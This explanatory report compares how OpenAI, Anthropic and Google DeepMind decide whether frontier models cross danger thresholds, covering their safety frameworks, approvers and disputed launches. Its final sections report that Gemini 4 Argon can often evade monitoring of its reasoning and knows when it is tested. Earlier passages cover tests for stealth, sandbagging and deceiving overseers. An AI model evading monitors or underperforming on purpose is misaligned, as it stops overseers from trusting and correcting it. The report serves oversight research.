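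OpenAI gave only a brief account of who approved the launch. It said an internal report on the safeguards informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The account did not mention the board's committee. Under version 2, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had designated, but OpenAI did not disclose which of them made it.

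### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

Arguments about whether OpenAI follows its published rules predate Astra. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched a coding model. OpenAI faced a stricter instruction with Astra. Version 2 directs the company to "halt further development" if a model is at Critical in cybersecurity, until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

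On 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that a significant number of jobs remained paused, while some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August.

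OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In the August post, it gave both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it attributed the two-week pause to the attack. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was applying the halt rule.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The framework requires more than a slowdown for a Critical model, but OpenAI has two possible defences.

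One is that OpenAI had not yet found Astra to be Critical on 7 August. This is hard to accept as a general principle, because it would let a developer keep training while it was unsure, which is when a halt would be most useful. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided the problem by treating uncertain cases as having crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's better defence is that the halt rule only required it to have "specified" the safeguards a Critical model needed, not finished building them, before development continued. If it had specified them by 7 August, it broke no rule by carrying on. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined stronger security requirements over the weeks following the Hugging Face attack, but it did not say when it had finished, so it is unclear whether it complied.

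It also depends on the standard for Critical models, which version 2 does not contain. Its security requirements and example safeguards are for High models. In the system card, OpenAI described Astra's protections as building on those for Sol, a High model, and concluded that they sufficiently minimised the risk. Under version 2, OpenAI should also set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. The card gives measurements, such as the 91.5% refusal rate, but not the minimums. Readers can see that OpenAI protected Astra better than Sol, but they cannot check whether that was enough for a Critical model.

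A critic identified this gap when version 2 came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly left out how much assurance OpenAI needed, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Judging by OpenAI's assessment of Astra, that criticism was right.

OpenAI did better on a separate requirement that a Critical model have working safeguards during development. Pausing each job until it met the new controls was a reasonable way to comply, and the company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It also accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the slowdown as a partial role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious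 company in public.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it judged Astra using version 2's exact definition of Critical.

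OpenAI had expected to finish the update sooner but had not promised to, so the delay broke no firm commitment. It still mattered, because the update was the natural place to set out a Critical standard before the company had a finished model waiting for release. Axios reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical, which was a good reason to complete a rewrite before August 2026.

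## Who makes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy determinations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Several teams give them evidence, and the board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn what they decided. The rules come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has published in three main versions, dated September 2023, October 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic built its arrangement around an officer, whereas OpenAI used a team, and people later argued over whether that team still existed. Much of Anthropic's arrangement therefore depends on what the officer can do and who can object.

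### The officer, the testers and the Trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the policy is sound and the company follows it. The officer approves training and deployment decisions, checks large contracts against the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of breaches and decides how to interpret unclear wording in the policy.

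Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). When Anthropic announced version 2 of the policy in October 2024, it named Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, as McCandlish's successor. Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4, from July 2026, names the officer, so readers can't tell from the policy alone whether someone has replaced Kaplan.

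The advantage of giving the job to people this senior is that Anthropic's RSO takes part in the decision, whereas OpenAI's heads of Preparedness could only make recommendations. The drawback is that a chief science officer helps build the models he is judging.

In the same October announcement, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams that have to carry out the policy. The RSO and the chief executive kept the power to approve models.

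According to Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, runs the evaluations and writes a report. The Alignment Stress-Testing team then independently reviews and criticises that report, and the RSO and the chief executive receive both documents. This is a good arrangement because the people deciding see the objections in the critics' own words, but it isn't guaranteed. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic promised only to seek feedback from "internal teams with visibility into the relevant activities", so it could drop the stress-testing team without changing the policy.

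The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to represent interests other than the shareholders'. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's description of it as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees' main power is that they can eventually elect a majority of the board. Under version 2 of the policy, they had no vote on decisions about models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust.

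Some readers doubted early on that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* cited as evidence a claim about shareholders' interests, apparently made by Anthropic's general counsel, but thought the claim was probably wrong in law. The commenter argued that because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board could dismiss the chief executive for the public's benefit and win in court, provided it had considered the shareholders through a reasonable process. If that is right, the question is whether the board and trustees would be willing to act.

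### The lapses of the first year

When Anthropic wrote version 2, it also reviewed how well it had followed version 1. Anthropic admitted to four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which on one reading of version 1 it had to do.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
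- In one risk area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1 called for.

The missing elicitation seems the most serious of these, though Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in its internal report and thought the gaps were unlikely to have hidden much. It said it had relied on observation and rough estimates for the buffer because its techniques could not produce confident predictions. It judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, but nobody outside the company checked that judgement.

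Anthropic mostly responded by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval between assessments to six months, because the old deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also replaced the fixed buffer and the list of prescribed tests with a requirement that staff argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is probably better science, but it makes breaches harder to spot than a missed deadline, because honest people can disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Anthropic partly made up for this by promising to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

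### Version 2 step by step

Heron, the invented model in the opening section, went through most of the tests in version 2 of the policy. The steps below, from Anthropic's version 2.2, show who had to act at each point.

1. Staff make a preliminary assessment of whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully. The compute and six-month triggers described earlier settle this, and the RSO can order a full assessment without either.
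2. In a full assessment, staff must show that they have covered every threat that matters and that the tests, with proper elicitation, give strong evidence the model lacks the dangerous skill. They must also forecast how far results might improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month.
3. Staff write a Capability Report with a recommendation. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the case is good enough and settle any questions about deployment.
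4. If those two decide to launch, they send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Trust beforehand. Neither body has to approve.
5. If the case is not good enough, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold and moves it to stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. Staff write a Safeguards Report, the same two people judge it, and they must approve the safeguards again at least once a year. Staff also check that the model doesn't need the level above.
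6. If the safeguards aren't ready, the chief executive and the RSO can approve interim measures that give the same assurance, such as using a weaker model for one subject. If even those fail, Anthropic withdraws the model or, where the problem is security, deletes its weights.

If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic had not yet put it in place, the company would also pause training on any new model that was at least as capable. Only missing security triggered this pause. If a model lacked adequate protection against misuse, Anthropic could not put it on general release but could keep training its successor.

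The same two people decide at every step, and version 2.2 of the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Internal and outside experts comment on each report, but Anthropic expected to use most comments to improve later assessments. For high-stakes decisions, it said only that the pair would "likely" seek feedback before deciding.

An employee who thought Anthropic had broken the policy could tell the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) anonymously. Anthropic promised to investigate these reports and to protect the employees who made them from retaliation. The RSO had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk, but could report minor ones in a quarterly summary. Employees could raise broader concerns, including about the models' overall risk, through separate channels. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current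 or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

This arrangement was weak because the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) received complaints about decisions that the RSO had approved. Version 2.2 dealt with this only by providing a route to the board for complaints about the RSO's conduct. Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something was a breach. Under version 3.4, staff can also report to at least one executive who is not under the RSO.

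### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic launched under ASL-3. The threshold was the one used for Heron, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured a model's help against what people with basic technical training could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge.

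Under step 5, Anthropic only had to find that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold. It had ruled this out for its earlier models. The company activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, concluded that the model did not need ASL-4, and launched the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the old ASL-2 standard.

This is the best example of version 2 working as designed, with the burden of proof on the people who wanted weaker safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that it had developed better classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, because it needed to meet ASL-3, and that the whole standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

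On 14 May, eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which would apply to the model. The standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The change extended this exemption to all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required protection against employees without such access and against outside groups such as criminal hackers and terrorists.

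Anthropic argued that the danger from novices seeking weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a company that decides its standard is too broad just before it has to meet it should expect suspicion. The RSO and the chief executive themselves proposed such changes.

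Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, reasoning that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. ASL-4 was still largely undefined when Opus 4 launched.

### What version 3 changed

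Version 2.2 also had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that the process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

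Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole procedure. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The table compares the last revision of version 2 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What staff write | A case that a notably stronger model is well below the thresholds, or that its safeguards are enough | A Risk Report every three to six months on the models in use, including whether their benefits justify the risks |
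| Who approves it | Chief executive and RSO | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the case depends heavily on comparisons with rivals |
| If the evidence is unclear | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | No fixed rule |
| If safeguards fall short | Restrict deployment and pause training of comparable models until security is adequate | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |

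Experts inside the company draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the RSO make the final decision. The drafters used to answer a narrow question about one model's abilities, but now they also have to weigh how safeguards and threats interact across all the company's public models and some of its internal ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned. A second review is welcome, but this one is awkward because Claude is itself an Anthropic model.

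The July revision requires Anthropic to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance saw it. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. Two hundred is still a lot of people who could object, though the policy does not specify how Anthropic should choose them.

Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. It also votes, along with the board, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends in large part on the argument that rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger small. Sceptical scrutiny matters most for that argument, but the RSO presumably decides whether a case meets this condition, since version 3.4 gives the RSO the judgement calls on how to apply the policy.

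The board and the Trust may have slightly less oversight of ordinary decisions under version 3.4 than they had under version 2. Under version 2, they received the papers before a launch that had needed a full assessment. Under version 3.4, they receive a Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the RSO approve it, and the Trust gets regular briefings between reports.

### The pause commitment

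*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, summarises Anthropic's original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it accompanies a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress.

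- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

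If a careless rival is instead three months behind, Anthropic has no commitment to wait, however dangerous its own model is. It also has no commitment to wait if its model can help design new biological weapons but can't automate AI research, because such a model isn't "highly capable" in this sense. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and version 3.4 says that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but this leaves the decision to the people the old rule was supposed to bind.

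Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops to improve its protections while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had other reasons for changing the policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals of the danger, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade many people, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined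 ASL-4 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but says it preferred to change the policy openly before reaching that level.

The critics' first complaint is about trust. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment, unlike any vague promise not to advance AI capabilities, and had invited people to hold the company to it. The critic exempted Holden Karnofsky, a participant in the discussion, and called his comments clear and consistent over time. Another participant disputed that, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

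Anthropic can answer that its commitment already had an exception. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. But the exception depended on a rival creating such a risk, and Anthropic dropped the general commitment before claiming that any rival had done so.

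The collective action argument is serious, and a lone pause could be useless, but every leading developer can make the same argument. If each one acts on the belief that it is more careful than the rest and therefore must not fall behind, none of them will pause.

Anthropic's own account of the old policy's successes also counts against the change. The company says the policy forced it to build better safeguards, because staff knew that models could not launch without them. Version 3 replaces much of that pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The prospect of public embarrassment is some incentive to meet a goal, but a much weaker one than a blocked launch.

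### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

The biology finding for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, shows how the new rules work in practice. Version 3 has two thresholds in this area. CB-1 covers known weapons and is close to the old threshold for Opus 4, while CB-2 covers new weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic places a model at CB-2 if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The team must be able to go from design to release with a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

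Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, to be below CB-2. It reached the same finding for Opus 5.5 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying.

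Comparing each new model with an earlier one is a sensible way to handle a series of similar models, but any mistake about the first carries over to the rest. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, the company held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Version 2 of the policy would have required the chief executive and the RSO to ask whether that uncertainty was enough to treat the model as over the threshold, as it had been for Opus 4, but version 3.4 does not.

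The definition of CB-2 had also changed in May. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the earlier wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. It looks like a more substantial change, because a model could speed up a team of good biologists considerably without being able to replace a world-class one. Anthropic says it kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model's failures limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise", which is the new test. It is unclear whether the model would have reached CB-2 under the old wording.

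The finding may have made little difference to the safeguards. Under version 2, Anthropic expected a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme to need ASL-4 safeguards, and would have had to restrict the model if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.4 calls for a CB-2 model to have protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and for Anthropic to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. Anthropic was already launching Opus 5.5 with the "expanded biological safeguards" it had used for its Fable models. The assessors therefore had less reason to fear the consequences of a CB-2 finding, which should make it easier to reach honestly, but the finding would also have restrained the company less.

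On AI research, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic had recently changed this threshold too. In July, it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress steady. It said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

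Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that outside organisations, including METR, tested the model before its release. The approval was internal. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, and a launch between two Risk Reports needs no vote from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust have more influence over the policy's definitions, since the board must approve any change to the policy and consult the Trust first. But the chief executive and the RSO propose the changes, so they draft the thresholds and also judge which models have crossed them.

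## Google DeepMind and its Frontier Safety Framework

At Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, researchers do the work of an assessment unit and internal councils approve the results. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The latest version explains in some detail how Google assesses a model, but it doesn't name the people who approve the result.

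### The teams and the councils

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, written by Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan in August 2024, is the clearest public account of the teams. Their team had two halves. One did alignment research, such as studying what happens inside a model when it answers a question. The other, Frontier Safety, worked on the framework and developed and ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. The team was part of a larger organisation under Dragan, which also included the staff who did safety training for the then-current Gemini models.

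At Google DeepMind, unlike at OpenAI in 2023, the two kinds of researcher were colleagues and reported to the same boss as people who worked directly on the product.

The structure may have changed since 2024, but Dragan still helps explain this work to the public. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), she wrote the post announcing version 3.0 of the framework with Four Flynn and Helen King. With Raluca Ada Popa, she also wrote the safety post for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 13 October 2026).

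Version 2.0 named three bodies that might approve Google's response when a model set off a warning: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council. It gave these as examples and did not specify which would handle a given case. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025), Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

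Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" instead. Its new single-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no council or job title. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called this section thin and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, because one sentence in version 2.0 gave more detail about who decides than the whole new section does, and both OpenAI and Anthropic identify the post that has the final say.

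### From early warning to approval

Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 pairs each CCL with a recommended level of security for the model's weights, using a scale based on one from the research organisation RAND.

| Danger | The CCL in version 3.1 | Security level |
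| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| AI research, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

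The framework also includes an exploratory CCL for manipulation. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover significant but not severe harm. One TCL concerns weapons, and the other concerns models that could evade human oversight.

If Google had built Heron, the invented model from the opening section, staff would assess it against these levels before its first external release. They would use what Google calls early warning evaluations and set an alert threshold for each CCL, which is meant to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The threshold can be based on expert opinion as well as scores.

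Suppose Heron passes the alert threshold for weapons. Staff then estimate how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which will usually mean applying safeguards. But if they think the risk is still acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That can be reasonable, since tests do become too easy, but it also lets staff respond to an alert by changing what triggers the next one. Under version 2.0, the councils approved the response plan, whereas the approval required by version 3.1 comes later, just before release.

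If Heron has reached the CCL itself, staff build safeguards, try to break them, and write a residual risk assessment with a safety case. Google can release Heron only after the governance function accepts that the remaining risk is low enough. The assessors may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will offer the model, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. They may also consider whether a rival's public model has the same ability with weaker protection, in which case Heron would add little danger. Google's framework, unlike Anthropic's, requires no extra approval when a case depends heavily on this comparison.

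This review covers only releases outside Google for weapons and cyberattacks, but it also covers risky uses inside the company for the AI research levels and the oversight TCL. In either case, Google can keep training a model that lacks safeguards against misuse or misalignment. Only poor security can stop further training, and Google may accept security below the recommended level if, for instance, it matches what other companies use for similar models. OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models is much stricter as written.

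Google justifies the loose security rule by arguing that strong protection by one company does little for society if others leave equally capable models exposed. Anthropic made a similar case for dropping its pause commitment. In cybersecurity, Google also judges that automated defences could limit the damage from a stolen model, so security above level 2+ is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It still expects well-resourced states to be interested in stealing such a model.

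### How the framework changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It came out days before the Seoul summit and was, by frontierrisk's count, the third such framework from a frontier company. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) added recommended security levels and a more consistent procedure for applying safeguards. It was also the first version to address a model that deliberately deceives its overseers. The company said it had by then built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

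Version 3.0 added manipulation to the risks covered. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also defined the CCLs more precisely, to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment, and had introduced explicit decisions about whether a risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 introduced the TCLs and merged misalignment with AI research.

Over these two years the rules came to depend more on judgement. In version 1.0 Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further training. Version 3.1 sets no such intervals. Once a model has been released, a new version of it needs a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and staff believe the gain could undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable.

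The cyber CCL also no longer has a numerical threshold. In version 2.0, a model reached it if its help cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Under the present wording, a model reaches it if its help is "sufficient" to add expected harm on a severe scale. A tenfold saving is hard to measure and cost was never the real concern, so the new wording may be closer to the danger. But it is much harder for an outsider to show that Google is wrong about whether help is sufficient than to dispute an estimate of cost.

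### Where the tests come from

Google DeepMind's researchers publish many of the tests its assessors use, and several of the papers came out shortly before the matching part of the framework. Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* in March 2024, two months before version 1.0 of the framework. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model could spread copies of itself) and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

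The cyber tests are based on data from Google's threat intelligence staff, who collected more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. A university group would struggle to get that evidence. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues identified seven typical patterns of attack in the data and built 50 challenges around the stages where attackers spend the most effort. Flynn and Popa, who co-wrote the paper and helped design the tests, later helped explain Google's safety rules and findings to the public.

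In 2025 the company's researchers designed five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed two of the stealth tests and three of the situational awareness tests. The researchers concluded that those models could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. Version 3.1 then made stealth and situational awareness a TCL. It refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, another Google DeepMind paper, for details of possible safeguards.

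Research and the administration of the framework are about as close at Google DeepMind as they can be. The people who apply the tests understand their weaknesses, and publication lets outsiders criticise the methods. The drawback is that one organisation develops the theory of the danger, writes the threshold, builds the test and interprets the score. If its researchers have misunderstood how an attack would happen, all four will contain the same mistake. Outside testers, or council members who had no part in the research, could catch it, but version 3.1 of the framework doesn't say who sits on the council.

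### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of two promises, one Google made to the US government in July 2023 and another it made at an international summit in 2024.

Google replied that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that such releases let the company put a model out in a limited way and learn from feedback. She said Google had already done safety testing and would publish a model card, its name for a system card, when the model became generally available.

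The American promise was to publish reports on all significant new public releases, so the argument depends on whether an experimental release counts as one. It seems to, because Google had opened the model to ordinary users of its Gemini app, and a person who wanted help with an attack would have had the same access whatever the label. Doshi's answer does mean that the complaint was about Google not publishing the tests, rather than skipping them.

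Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, appeared about three weeks after the launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed the promise of separate reports from the card's opening note and written instead that it might update cards with new evaluations. Perhaps it had decided to put the results in the cards, but the change made it harder to tell what Google was still committed to publishing.

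The dispute continued in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute.

In its technical report on the 2.5 family that June, Google disclosed an important result that had been missing: Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for the cyber CCL. Staff had tested it on hacking challenges of increasing difficulty, and it did much better on the hard ones than earlier Gemini models had. Google found that the model had not reached the CCL itself, but thought a revised version might do so within months. In response, it planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up work on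 safeguards.

The mechanism worked as Google designed it. Staff saw a warning, judged the distance to the real threshold and started preparing. This is also the best argument against the delay in publishing, because the public was already using a model that had triggered one of Google's early warnings. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025, reports a similar warning for weapons. Google found that this version, which spends longer reasoning, had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to be considered at the alert threshold.

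### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. Version 3.1 of the framework lets the governance function approve a small, low-risk release like this one before staff have finished a full assessment.

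Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and runs to 217 pages. The assessment for biological and other weapons covers the CCL, the lower TCL, outside testing, and whether Argon might detect a test and deliberately underperform. The cyber assessment describes elicitation separately. Separate chapters examine how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks.

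The main finding is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", as thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes it. Three thresholds are involved:

- the cyber CCL
- the weapons CCL, because of the biological information Argon can provide
- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which it shares with the research tests of 2025

"Unmitigated" means that the finding describes Argon without its safeguards. "Approaching" is less clear, because Google needs a safety case under version 3.1 for a model that has reached a CCL, and the finding does not establish whether Argon has reached one. The practical difference may have been small, since Google did apply new safeguards and test them.

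Oddly, the cyber finding had also changed little. In June 2025 Google thought a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the cyber CCL within months. Sixteen months later, it still said only that Argon, a far stronger model, might be getting close. The first alert may have been cautious, as alerts are meant to be. But Google rewrote the definition of the CCL in between, so nobody can say how much of the gap between the forecast and the later finding comes from the models and how much from the new wording.

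Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. It reported that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

Google responded by training Argon to behave safely and adding classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's output. It also watches for misuse after launch and acts against offending accounts. To address the danger from Argon itself, Google built a platform that monitors the model's actions and written reasoning when Argon works as an agent, with a team to respond to alerts. Google called monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques and said it avoids training the model against these monitors so that the reasoning stays informative.

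According to thezvi, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. It is also much more aware than earlier Gemini models that it is being tested. OpenAI ran into a similar problem with Astra. The drop in performance is somewhat reassuring, since the most dangerous tasks are likely to be hard ones, but the next model may not show the same drop.

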